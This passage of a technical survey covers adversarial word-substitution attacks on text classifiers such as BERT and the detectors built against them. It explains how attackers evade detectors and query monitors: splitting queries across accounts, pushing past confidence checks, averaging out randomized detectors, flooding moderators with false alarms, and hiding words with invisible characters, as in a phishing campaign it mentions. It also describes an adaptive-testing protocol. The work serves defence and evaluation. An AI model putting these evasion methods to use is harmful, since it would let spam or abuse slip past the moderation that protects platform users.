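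Robust density estimation (RDE) instead examines the classifier's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it chooses a class. Texts of the same class usually have similar features, and an altered text may have unusual ones for the class it ends up in. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, describe the score as a Mahalanobis distance:

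$$d(x) = (z - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z - \mu)$$

where $z$ holds the text's features, $\mu$ is their average over the training texts of the predicted class, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary together. Suppose there are two independent features, with variances of 4 and 1. A text that is 4 units from the average on the first feature scores $16/4 = 4$, while one that is 4 units away on the second scores $16/1 = 16$, because that feature normally varies less.

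### Masking the words that may hold the wrong prediction

Most attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, so the wrong prediction is often fragile. Hiding the replaced words should therefore change the classifier's confidence much more than hiding a few words of an ordinary text. The main difficulty for a detector is finding which words to hide.

GradMask uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that most influence the prediction. It masks one or two of them by replacing each with a blank, then measures the change in confidence. In an unaltered review, the most influential words are usually the ones that express the opinion, so masking more words produces more false alarms.

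Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure the change in the text's embedding instead of the change in confidence. GPS ranks the words by gradient and masks the top 20 one at a time. For each masked word $k$ it computes

$$s_k = 1 - \cos(e, e_k)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the full text and $e_k$ is the embedding with that word masked. A small neural network then classifies the text as altered or unaltered from these values, the words' gradient scores and their positions.

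The average value of $s_k$ was 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in unaltered ones. Tuck and Verma argue that the replaced words are unusually sensitive to masking. But masking 20 words chosen at random gave almost the same ratio between altered and unaltered texts (1.88, compared with 1.93 for words chosen by gradient), which suggests that the whole embedding of an altered text is less stable. GPS still detected altered texts more accurately when it chose words by gradient, averaging about 88% across 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, compared with 78% when it chose words at random.

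Half of the test texts were altered, so guessing would be 50% accurate. GPS's accuracy was below 85% in five of the 18 combinations, although Tuck and Verma describe it as over 85%. Its accuracy averaged 93% against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, 89% against TextFooler and 83% against BERT-Attack. The lowest accuracy was 75.5%, against BERT-Attack on long film reviews.

GPS also needs labelled examples of altered texts for training. A version trained only on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 score of 0.65 against BERT-Attack, while one trained on TextFooler had 0.84. F1 combines the share of altered texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Training GPS on misspellings may therefore give poor protection against synonym swaps.

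### RTD-Guard

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds suspicious words with part of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. During ELECTRA's training, a generator network filled about 15% of the positions in a text with plausible substitutes, and a discriminator network classified every position as original or replaced. Synonym attacks also replace words in an existing text, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training.

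1. Run the discriminator on the text to get the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Run the target classifier on the original and masked texts.
4. Compute the score from the two confidences in the class $c$ that the classifier predicted for the original text.
5. Flag the text if the score is above a threshold $\tau$.

The score is the squared difference

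$$S_x = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2$$

where $x^m$ is the masked text. The default threshold is 0.09, so RTD-Guard flags a text if masking moves the confidence by more than 30 points in either direction.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed the classifier's prediction from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" in the headline. The classifier then predicted science and technology again with 96% confidence, leaving at most 4% for world news. The score was therefore at least $(0.54 - 0.04)^2 = 0.25$, well above the threshold.

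Masking the suspicious tokens also restored the right prediction here, but detection doesn't require a corrected prediction. On AG News, deleting those tokens or replacing them with a language model's guesses worked nearly as well as masking. Even the smallest discriminator, with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, lost less than 3 points of AUC (a measure of how well scores separate altered from unaltered texts) against each of the four attacks on that dataset.

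RTD-Guard needs a discriminator for the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues say it doesn't yet work reliably across languages. They tested it only on word-level attacks against BERT.

### What access each detector needs

The table shows how many times each detector runs the target classifier on a text of $n$ words, including the ordinary prediction. The running times are for 2,444 AG News texts in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

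| Detector | Access the defender needs | Classifier runs | Learns from altered texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 1 | no | 123 s |
| FGWS | confidence scores and word counts | 2 | only to tune its settings | 78 s |
| WDR | raw scores | $n + 1$ | yes | 384 s |
| RDE | internal features and training texts | 1 | no | 64 s |
| GradMask | gradients | 2, plus a backward pass | no | 168 s |
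| GPS | gradients and embeddings | 21, plus a backward pass | yes | not tested |
| RTD-Guard | confidence scores | 2 | no | 35 s |

A company that runs its own classifier can use any of these detectors. One that buys predictions from another company's service can't use RDE, GradMask or GPS, and may find WDR too expensive if it pays for each query. RTD-Guard was the fastest of the detectors tested. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds, and adding RTD-Guard makes each prediction about four times slower, so Zhu and colleagues understate the difference when they call RTD-Guard's time only marginally higher.

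### Do closer paraphrases escape detection?

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of altered texts caught against the share of unaltered texts flagged. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Suppose three altered texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three unaltered texts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The altered text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%, compared with 50% for random scores.

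Zhu and colleagues tested TextFooler and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with the stricter limits on meaning and grammar that Morris and colleagues set. The table shows the results on AG News. Its last two columns give the share of altered texts caught at a threshold that flags 10% of unaltered ones.

| Detector | AUC, TextFooler | AUC, TF-adj | Caught, TextFooler | Caught, TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
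| Perplexity | 88.6% | 65.9% | 69.5% | 31.4% |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| RDE | 97.1% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| WDR | 97.2% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| GradMask | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

Perplexity detection depends on how unusual a text is as a whole, so closer paraphrases greatly weaken it. A text with a few grammatical, well-chosen synonyms may be no more unusual than ordinary writing. FGWS is less effective when the replacements are common words that it doesn't try to change.

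RTD-Guard always masks the five tokens that look most suspicious compared with the rest of the text, even if none of them is very odd. It then uses how the classifier's output changes as evidence that the text was altered. An attacker can choose a more natural synonym, but the wrong prediction still depends on that word.

WDR also lost only 0.9 points of AUC, and RDE lost 1.7. The advantage over perplexity therefore comes mostly from examining the classifier's behaviour, and RTD-Guard's way of choosing words is only one way to do that. On long film reviews altered by TF-adj, RDE did better than RTD-Guard, with an AUC of 98.0% against 96.5%.

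The perfect detection rate for TF-adj probably rests on few texts, because such strict limits block most attacks, as Morris and colleagues found.

It is also unclear how much of this success could be achieved using the classifier's confidence alone. In the three altered news items that Zhu and colleagues print, the classifier's confidence in the wrong class was 54%, 72% and 63%, while its confidence in the right class was at least 97% for each original. A rule that flagged every prediction below 80% confidence would have caught all three without a discriminator, but the comparison doesn't include this natural baseline. An attacker can also keep searching until the classifier is confident in the wrong class, which can defeat detectors that rely on fragile predictions.

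Short texts may be harder for these detectors. The three datasets in the RTD-Guard comparison have median lengths of 44 words or more, so masking five tokens hides only a small part of a typical text. In a 20-word review, five tokens could include most of the opinion. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) retested WDR and FGWS on equal numbers of unaltered texts and texts altered by PWWS. On AG News, WDR's accuracy was 92% to 94%, depending on the classifier. On film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, it ranged from 55.5%, barely better than guessing, to 77.1%. FGWS, which relies on rare words, did better on those sentences, at 82% to 84%, but PWWS makes its task easier by not limiting replacements to close paraphrases.

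### Most flags can be wrong even when detection is good

RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's altered texts on AG News with 10% false positives, which sounds good enough to use. Suppose a filter with a detector this accurate receives a million messages a day, of which one in 1,000 is altered.

| | Altered | Unaltered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 975 | 99,900 | 100,875 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 899,100 | 899,125 |

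Only 975 of the 100,875 flags (0.97%) are correct. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per flagged message, checking a day's flags would take about 840 hours.

For a detector that catches a share $t$ of altered texts and flags a share $a$ of unaltered ones, when a share $\pi$ of all texts are altered, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

If half the texts in a test set were altered, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. During a spam campaign in which one message in 50 is altered, about 17% of its flags would be correct. If only one text in 1,000 were altered, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the flags to be correct, about 100 times lower than the rate in the test. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many attacks RTD-Guard would catch at that rate.

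A high AUC can hide a high false positive rate. Colombo and colleagues propose a detector called LAROUSSE, which measures how deep a text's internal features lie among those of training texts from the predicted class. Against nine attacks on RoBERTa, its AUC averaged 93.4%, but catching 90% of the altered texts meant flagging 29% of the unaltered ones. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, using BERT's raw scores instead of its last-layer features raised the average AUC only from 88.8% to 90.1%, but cut the false positive rate at 90% detection from 49.7% to 32.3%.

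The false positive rate also depends on which unaltered texts are in the test. When Colombo and colleagues drew different samples, the rate varied by more than 30 percentage points for two attacks on long film reviews. An operator therefore needs to measure false positives on a large sample of real traffic, including the names, slang and misspellings its users write.

A false alarm does less harm if it doesn't lead straight to human review. In the setup Rusert describes, the detector checks only messages the classifier allowed through, because the classifier has already blocked the rest. An operator could also send flagged messages to a slower, stronger classifier first, and ask people to read only those on which the two classifiers disagree.

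### Monitoring queries for near-copies

The operator can also look for the series of queries an attacker used to produce an altered text. The 42 queries in the earlier TextFooler example were all versions of one 20-word review. Each might pass as an ordinary review, but ordinary users rarely send dozens of versions of the same review.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks on image classifiers by keeping a record of past queries and looking for sequences of similar ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts of a stateful defence, besides the classifier: a way to turn each query into comparable features, a store of past queries, and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too similar to an old one, the operator can reject it or ban the account.

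Early monitors checked each account separately. In image tests reported in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022), one such monitor detected attacks after 52 to 54 queries and another after 111 to 115. An attacker who opened a new account after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries and completed the attack.

Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, which requires a fast way to search a large store. For text, it works as follows:

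1. Convert each word to its embedding, join the numbers into one long list, and round them.
2. Slide a short window along the list and turn the contents of each window into a hash, a code that changes completely if anything in the window changes.
3. Keep a fixed number of these hashes as the text's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

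In a simplified version with windows of five whole words, a 20-word review has 16 windows. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them and leaves 11, so the edited review still matches the original. But replacing every fifth word, four words in total, changes all 16 windows. A monitor of this kind could therefore miss an attack that rewrites the whole sentence for every query.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on long film reviews against TextFooler, another score-based attack called TextBugger, and a label-only attack. Without Blacklight, these attacks succeeded on 86% to 100% of texts and needed between 537 and 4,642 queries on average. Blacklight detected every attack, on average at the second query, and flagged at least 99.7% of all attack queries. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded. It also flagged 0.49% of harmless queries.

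This is strong evidence for long reviews, where changing one word leaves nearly all the text the same. It is weaker evidence for single sentences, and Li and colleagues used only images to test attacks designed to evade Blacklight.

The false positive rate may also be higher in practice. People write film reviews independently, but a mail filter receives newsletters that differ only in the recipient's name, and a social network receives copied jokes and corrected posts. Even a rate of 0.49% would produce about 1.7 million false flags a day on Twitter, based on the figure of 340 million daily tweets that Li and colleagues cite.

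*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes such false alarms partly to comparing single queries, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tries to separate attacks from harmless near-copies by tracking the classifier's confidence over time. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so confidence in the original class tends to follow a trend, while successive frames from a security camera show no such trend. The monitor collects at least 15 similar queries, then tests whether successive scores are correlated. It can use the scores available to the operator even if the attacker receives only labels.

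In one test on images, the average share of flagged queries that were harmless was at most 6% for this method and 42% for Blacklight with its default settings. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but that term normally means the share of harmless queries that a monitor flags. The method hasn't been tested on text, where a person repeatedly editing a post to get it past a filter might produce the same kind of trend as an attack.

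### Why 50 queries are harder to notice than 400

LBA's smallest budgets were 50 queries for a film-review sentence and 400 for a long film review. The monitor that examines confidence over time took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on small images and 45 on larger ones. If it needed 45 for text, the operator could respond to a 400-query attack with 355 queries left, but to a 50-query attack with only five left. The monitor needs at least 15 answers, so an attack that needs only ten would end before the monitor had enough.

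A smaller number of queries also gives a weak monitor fewer chances to find a match. Suppose an attacker disguises the queries so well that each one after the first has only a 1% chance of triggering a flag, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{49} \approx 39\% \quad\text{for 50 queries}, \qquad 1 - 0.99^{399} \approx 98\% \quad\text{for 400.}$$

The attacker can also spread 50 queries over ten accounts and send only five from each, while 400 queries would require 40 from each.

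Using fewer queries doesn't help an attacker avoid detection if the monitor recognises nearly every near-copy of an earlier query. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient image attacks by keeping only some of the queries from existing attacks. Even with as few as 50 queries left, the Blacklight monitor detected four of the attacks in every run and a fifth attack in 89% of runs. For text, it usually flagged the second query, so cutting an attack from 400 queries to 50 wouldn't help unless the attacker also made the queries less alike.

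Requiring closer paraphrases makes it harder for an attacker to evade the monitor by varying its queries. An attack that may change only one or two words has to send texts almost identical to the original, which helps the monitor but weakens perplexity detection. Attacks that start by replacing many words at random have more room to vary their queries, but the label-only attack in Blacklight's text tests sent 4,642 queries on average, and Blacklight caught it too.

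An attacker who fails more often also leaves more evidence. A spammer who succeeded on one text in ten, as PivotAttack did on Yelp reviews, would send about ten groups of near-copies for every message that got through.

When an attacker works on a substitute model, a monitor has no such groups of queries to find, so the operator has to rely on a detector that checks each text separately.

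## Testing a detector against an attacker who plans for it

Most attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, so the texts they produce tend to lie near the decision boundary. A detector that only flags low-confidence predictions will catch these texts, even if it can't recognise tampering.

Detector papers often rely on adversarial texts being close to the decision boundary, without testing an attacker who keeps searching until the classifier is confident in the wrong class. Zhu and colleagues assume that attacks often push a text only just across the boundary, and they let the attacker query the classifier but not their detector, RTD-Guard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present another detector in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*. It masks the most influential words one at a time, has a language model refill each blank, and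 counts how often the label changes. They say TextFooler's texts are relatively easy to detect because they stay close to the boundary. They argue that an attacker who knew of the detector would struggle, because the language model has learned only normal text, but they give no experiment to support this. Such an attacker could try changing several words that each support the wrong prediction, so that refilling one of them doesn't change the label.

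### Far-boundary texts

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, measured how much detectors depend on closeness to the boundary. They found that the altered texts RDE caught had a small gap between the two most probable classes, while those it missed had a large one. They then created far-boundary texts by adding a minimum confidence $\epsilon$ to the usual definition:

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad p\big(f(x') \mid x'\big) \ge \epsilon$$

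The attack's limits on similarity and grammar stay the same. Yin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.9 for three datasets and 0.7 for SNLI, so that the classifier's average confidence was about the same on altered and unaltered texts.

In a news item about Cisco investing in Japan, an ordinary attack changed "company" to "firm" and stopped with the classifier 63% confident in the wrong topic. The far-boundary version reached 95% confidence by changing "announced" to "mentioned", "years" to "decades" and "center" to "centre".

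The longer search is only a small burden for the attacker. Against BERT, TextFooler's average number of queries rose by 4% on Yelp, 10% on AG News and 14% on SST-2. Its success rate fell by four points on AG News and barely changed on the other two datasets.

Text quality also stayed about the same by the researchers' measures. On a five-point scale, crowdworkers' average rating for preserved meaning fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. LanguageTool found only slightly more grammatical errors. These averages can hide individual failures. For example, changing "five years" to "five decades" makes the Cisco story false without changing its topic.

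The table shows the share of texts altered by TextFooler that each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 10% of unaltered texts. The first figure is for ordinary attacks and the second is for far-boundary ones. "Confidence alone" flags the predictions with the lowest confidence, and DIST compares a text's distances from training texts of different classes.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
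|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 64% → 31% | 95% → 82% | 74% → 66% |
| RDE | 63% → 32% | 96% → 72% | 72% → 32% |
| DIST | 64% → 21% | 95% → 67% | 74% → 55% |
| FGWS | 63% → 62% | 83% → 85% | 67% → 72% |
| Perplexity | 31% → 42% | 76% → 83% | 46% → 50% |
| ADDMU | 67% → 62% | 99% → 98% | 79% → 73% |

On ordinary attacks, a simple confidence threshold did about as well as RDE. The RTD-Guard comparison, in which RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's texts on AG News, did not include this baseline. RDE's results were almost identical in the two tests, so the tests are probably comparable, and RTD-Guard's lead over a confidence threshold may be only about two points.

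Perplexity detection improved on far-boundary texts, probably because a more confident mistake takes more word changes.

RDE did badly on far-boundary texts from SST-2, where it caught half as many altered texts as before, but it remained well above chance, with an AUC of 81.5%. Yin and colleagues say that RDE and DIST did worse than random guessing on far-boundary texts because their F1 scores fell below 50 (RDE scored 45 on SST-2). That comparison is misleading because a detector that flipped a coin for each text would score 50 but would also flag half of the unaltered texts. A random detector that flagged only 10% of unaltered texts would score about 17.

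A detector using only confidence still caught 82% of the far-boundary texts on AG News, so a 90% target was too low for that dataset. The search stops soon after passing 90%, while most unaltered news items probably score much higher. Even when the two groups have the same average confidence, their scores can still differ enough to tell them apart.

Some developers put hidden statistical patterns, called watermarks, in generated text. Attackers of watermarks face a similar choice about when to stop. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) adds a tampering test that compares the scores of a public and a private detector. Attackers who kept editing after fooling the public detector evaded this test more often than those who stopped there, but they still succeeded less often than attackers without access to the public detector.

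### What ADDMU's uncertainty measures recover

ADDMU looks for signs that a confident prediction is unstable, using two measures.

ADDMU measures model uncertainty using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and normally runs only during training. It runs the classifier ten times with 20% of its units off and measures how much the probabilities vary.

Data uncertainty comes from masking random words. For $N$ masked copies $x_i$ of a text with predicted class $y$, it is

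$$DU(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - p_y(x_i)\big)$$

If the classifier's confidence in the predicted class is 0.95, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.35 on four masked copies, the data uncertainty is 0.40. In the main tests, ADDMU used 100 copies for most datasets and masked between 10% and 40% of the words.

ADDMU combines the two measures by finding, for each one, the share of unaltered texts that score at least as high as the suspect text, then multiplying the two shares. A lower product makes the text more suspicious. For example, if 10% of unaltered texts have at least as much model uncertainty as the suspect text and 2% have at least as much data uncertainty, the product is 0.002.

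ADDMU caught nearly as many far-boundary texts as ordinary ones in the table. Across all the tests, its AUC on far-boundary texts was 6.0 points higher than that of earlier detectors. But its catch rate still fell from 96% to 84% for texts altered by BAE on AG News, and from 69% to 54% for those altered by TextFooler on SNLI. It also needs access to the network to switch dropout on, and its two measures require well over 100 classifier runs per text in total.

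The test also leaves out an attacker who targets ADDMU itself. A far-boundary search raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong class for one exact text, while ADDMU checks many variations of that text. An attacker who knew this could search for replacements that also keep the wrong class likely when random words are missing.

Some of ADDMU's misses weren't really mistakes, because the attack had changed the text's sentiment. Yin and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the altered texts. Of the SST-2 texts altered by BAE, the sentiment had changed for readers in 60% of those ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen".

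### Randomised detection against an attacker who can query it

Wang, Xiong and He (2021) let the attacker target both the detector and the classifier in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*. Their detector, RS&V, makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each with random synonyms (80% for long film reviews), leaving the most common words unchanged. It adds up the classifier's raw scores over the copies and flags the text if the class with the highest total differs from the classifier's prediction for the original text.

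The idea is that an attack depends on a particular combination of replacements, and that substituting random synonyms breaks up that combination. Masking words at random has a similar effect. When the researchers masked 40% of the words in AG News items, the classifier still got more than 90% of the unattacked items right and recovered the correct class for half of the attacked ones. Synonyms worked better because they kept more of the meaning.

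The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network on AG News when each detector protects it. When a detector flags a text, it replaces the network's original prediction. The second column for each detector gives the accuracy when the attacker could query the detector too. HLBB is the label-only attack from 2020 described earlier.

| Attack | FGWS, unknown | FGWS, queried | RS&V, unknown | RS&V, queried |
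|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLBB | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit, since accuracy without any detector averaged 37% to 39%. Wang and colleagues suggest the attacks evaded it by using common replacement words, which FGWS doesn't try to change. FGWS had been one of the steadiest detectors on far-boundary texts, so doing well on those texts doesn't show that a detector can withstand an attacker who targets its rule.

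RS&V lost little because a greedy search compares candidates whose effects may differ by only a few points, and the noise from random substitutions can hide those differences. Suppose one replacement is truly two points better than another, and the average over 25 copies has a standard deviation of two points. A single comparison then picks the worse replacement about 24% of the time. A genetic search has the same difficulty choosing which texts to keep.

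But an attacker can average out the noise. Sending each candidate 16 times reduces the error rate in this example to about 0.2%, and increases the 42 queries in the earlier TextFooler example to 672. The randomness helps mainly by making the search take more queries, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can run RS&V locally as often as they like. Wang and colleagues don't describe an attack that averages repeated results.

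Because RS&V's verdicts depend partly on chance, an attacker can also resend a finished text until it gets through. If RS&V flags the text 80% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will probably succeed. A monitor that compares queries should notice ten identical messages, so the two kinds of detector work better together against this attack. RS&V's strong result also comes from one dataset and one older type of network.

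### RedHerring makes the detector raise false alarms

An attacker can also defeat a detector by making people distrust it. In the setup described earlier, where moderators check flagged posts, Rusert's RedHerring attack alters a post so that the detector flags it as an attack while the classifier still classifies it correctly.

RedHerring finds the word that matters most to the classifier, as score-based attacks do, and uses BERT to suggest words to insert beside it. It keeps an insertion if it triggers the detector and leaves the classifier's prediction correct. If none does both, it keeps the one that moves the detector's score furthest and goes on to the next word. In one film review, it changed "make the formula feel fresh" to "make the formula feel more fresh". The WDR detector then reported an attack with 80% confidence, while the classifier remained 93% confident in the right class.

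The table shows how often each detector flagged texts before and after RedHerring, averaged over three classifiers. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the input and flags any text whose label changes.

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 13% → 39% | 17% → 65% | 13% → 58% |
| IMDB | 14% → 34% | 11% → 82% | 23% → 44% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34% → 88% | 16% → 86% | 25% → 74% |
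| SST-2 | 37% → 92% | 26% → 85% | 33% → 74% |

Rusert counts each of these flags as an error, so detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset and detector. Classifier accuracy stayed the same or rose. But somebody did alter the texts, so flagging them is arguably right. A flag is an error only in the sense that the moderator finds nothing to correct. Even before the attack, WDR flagged more than a third of the unaltered film-review sentences, so it would have been hard to use on short texts anyway.

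Three annotators judged 40 texts of each kind, and their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of those altered by PWWS and 41% of those altered by RedHerring. This supports the claim that moderators would often think the detector was wrong, although the study was too short to show whether they would stop trusting it.

Wasted time is easier to estimate. If a spammer posted 10,000 harmless items like those in AG News, FGWS would normally flag about 1,700, and moderators would need 14 hours to review them at 30 seconds each. If RedHerring altered the items first, FGWS would flag 6,500, and reviewing them would take 54 hours. An operator who then raises the threshold or turns the detector off leaves the classifier exposed to ordinary attacks.

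RedHerring requires confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, and a website has no reason to publish the detector's scores. An outside attacker would have to build a copy of the detector and hope that attacks that work on the copy also work on the original.

### Why the confidence check creates a new gap

Rusert proposes ignoring the detector when the classifier's confidence exceeds a limit $C$. RedHerring is designed not to lower that confidence, while ordinary attacks usually lower it. With $C$ at about 0.9 on AG News, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 35% to 83%, but the share of PWWS texts it caught fell from 97% to 89%.

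This looks like a good trade-off only if attackers stop at the decision boundary. The classifier had at least 90% confidence in the wrong class for nearly all the far-boundary texts that Yin and colleagues made for AG News, so those texts would pass this check. TextFooler needed only 10% more queries to make them. An attacker who knew about the check could therefore bypass the detector by aiming for slightly more than 90% confidence.

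A RedHerring attacker can evade the check by choosing insertions that bring the classifier's confidence below 90% without changing its prediction. Two of the five examples Rusert prints already do this. In one, adding "heavily" before "flawed" left the classifier 58% confident in its prediction and WDR 94% confident that the text had been attacked.

Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped less. When Rusert attacked the retrained detector, its accuracy was between 12% and 16%, compared with between 3% and 11% before retraining. He leaves detectors that use randomness, such as RS&V, to future work.

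### The newest attacks and detectors remain untested against each other

No published study appears to run the label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026 against detectors from the same years. Guo and colleagues mention that sending many similar inputs raises the attacker's risk of exposure, but LBA's main tests measure text quality and the number of queries, without a detector. Liang and colleagues' research questions for PivotAttack don't include detection either. On the defenders' side, the RTD-Guard comparison uses four attacks from 2019 and 2020. The closest evidence is older, such as RS&V's results against HLBB.

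The newer attacks may be easier to detect than their small edits suggest, because they probably leave many texts close to the classifier's decision boundary. LBA restores as many original words as it can, and PivotAttack stops when the label flips.

A label-only attacker also can't see whether a text has reached 90% confidence. They could estimate it by masking random words in 20 copies and counting how often the classifier still gives the wrong label, but this would use a fifth of PivotAttack's 100 queries and 40% of LBA's smallest query budget. Evading a detector that relies on confidence may therefore make these attacks much less efficient, and so easier to notice.

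### A protocol for adaptive tests

1. Set the detector's threshold $\tau$ on unaltered texts from the service before running any attack, at a false positive rate the operator can afford. Check that rate on a second set of unaltered texts.
2. Test a simple confidence threshold at the same false positive rate. If the detector catches no more than this baseline, it probably adds little.
3. Give the attacker the detector's code, settings and scores, and let them query it freely. Then repeat the test with the access and query budget of a realistic attacker.
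4. Require several levels of confidence in the wrong class, such as 50%, 90% and 99%. Include the typical confidence for unaltered texts, and a value just above the limit of any confidence check.
5. Have the attack pursue both goals at once. With $D$ for the detector's score and $c$ for the most probable wrong class, it can minimise
$$J(x') = \max\big(0,\ \epsilon - f(x')_c\big) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ D(x') - \tau\big)$$
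This reaches zero when the classifier is confident enough in the wrong class and the detector stays silent. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.09$ and $\lambda = 1$. A text with 85% confidence and a detector score of 0.24 gets 0.20, while one with 75% and 0.05 gets 0.15, so the attack continues from the second. Try several values of $\lambda$, because a poor choice can make the search fail and the detector look strong.
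6. If the detector uses randomness, average repeated scores during the search. Test each finished text on fresh random draws, and report how often it passes.
7. Run the reverse attack as well, and count how many extra flags it causes on texts that the classifier still gets right.
8. Ask people to label samples of both the caught and the missed texts, so that changes in the true label don't count as failures of the detector.
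9. Report the share of all attacked texts that end up misclassified and unflagged, along with the queries sent to both systems. On SST-2, the figures from Yin and colleagues imply that TextFooler got about 35% of texts past both BERT and RDE when it stopped at the boundary, and about 65% when it aimed for 90% confidence. With ADDMU in place of RDE, the shares were about 31% and 36%.

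## Recovering the correct prediction from an altered text

An operator who suspects that someone has tampered with a message can block it, send it to a reviewer, or try to recover the prediction that the classifier would have made without the attack. Recovery doesn't require a detector, because it can run on every message.

To recover the correct prediction, a defender needs a step $r$ for which $f(r(x')) = y$. This is less demanding than restoring the original words, which requires $r(x') = x$. Suppose an attacker replaces "funny" with "humorous" in a film review, and the recovery step changes it to "amusing". The reviewer's word is still missing, but the attack fails if the classifier rates the review as positive again.

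### Hidden and look-alike characters

Some attacks insert invisible characters into words or replace Latin letters with nearly identical Cyrillic ones. The text looks the same on screen, so there is usually only one plausible original, and a simple program can restore it.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a cleaning step on nine classifiers that distinguish human from machine writing. The step deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and converts unusual versions of a character to the plain one. It exactly restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters. One classifier wrongly labeled 98.5% of human documents containing invisible characters as machine-written before cleaning, and 1.0% after.

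Only 31% of the documents with look-alike letters were restored exactly, because the table lacked one of the two substitutes for a capital I. The classifiers still detected 86% to 104% as much machine writing in the restored documents as in the unaltered ones, so a few wrong characters hardly affected the labels.

A longer table did more harm than good. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, publishes a list of 1,861 such pairs. Using it changed 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and four of the nine classifiers then wrongly flagged more human writing. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) recommends cleaning incoming texts but not the training data, because altered examples in the training data teach the classifier to handle such characters.

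Attackers use these tricks on a large scale. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that hid words like "funding" from mail filters by putting an invisible character in the middle. Microsoft's rule for spotting such characters matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

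Other parts of Microsoft's filter, such as checks on senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the hidden characters. That figure doesn't measure how many a text classifier alone would have missed. Microsoft advises operators to remove invisible characters before looking for suspicious words, but also to treat the characters as a warning sign, since ordinary mail rarely contains them. A filter should therefore record them before deleting them.

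Cleaning characters doesn't help against ordinary letters that a message's formatting makes invisible. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found look-alike letters in only one phishing email (0.26% of its sample), but long, invisible strings of random characters in 58 (15%). Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text, which should exclude such strings.

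### Repairing most of the words may not be enough

Character cleaning can't undo word substitution. Shill and Nandi's program restored none of the documents altered with synonyms. If a review contains "humorous", the word might have replaced "funny", "amusing" or "witty", or the reviewer might have written it.

Misspellings are easier to spot but still hard to repair reliably. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped neighbouring letters in 10% of the words in maths problems and in yes/no questions about a passage. A repair program given only the misspelt text restored 67% to 70% of the altered words. Across eight combinations of language model and task, the repairs never significantly improved accuracy, and in one they significantly lowered it.

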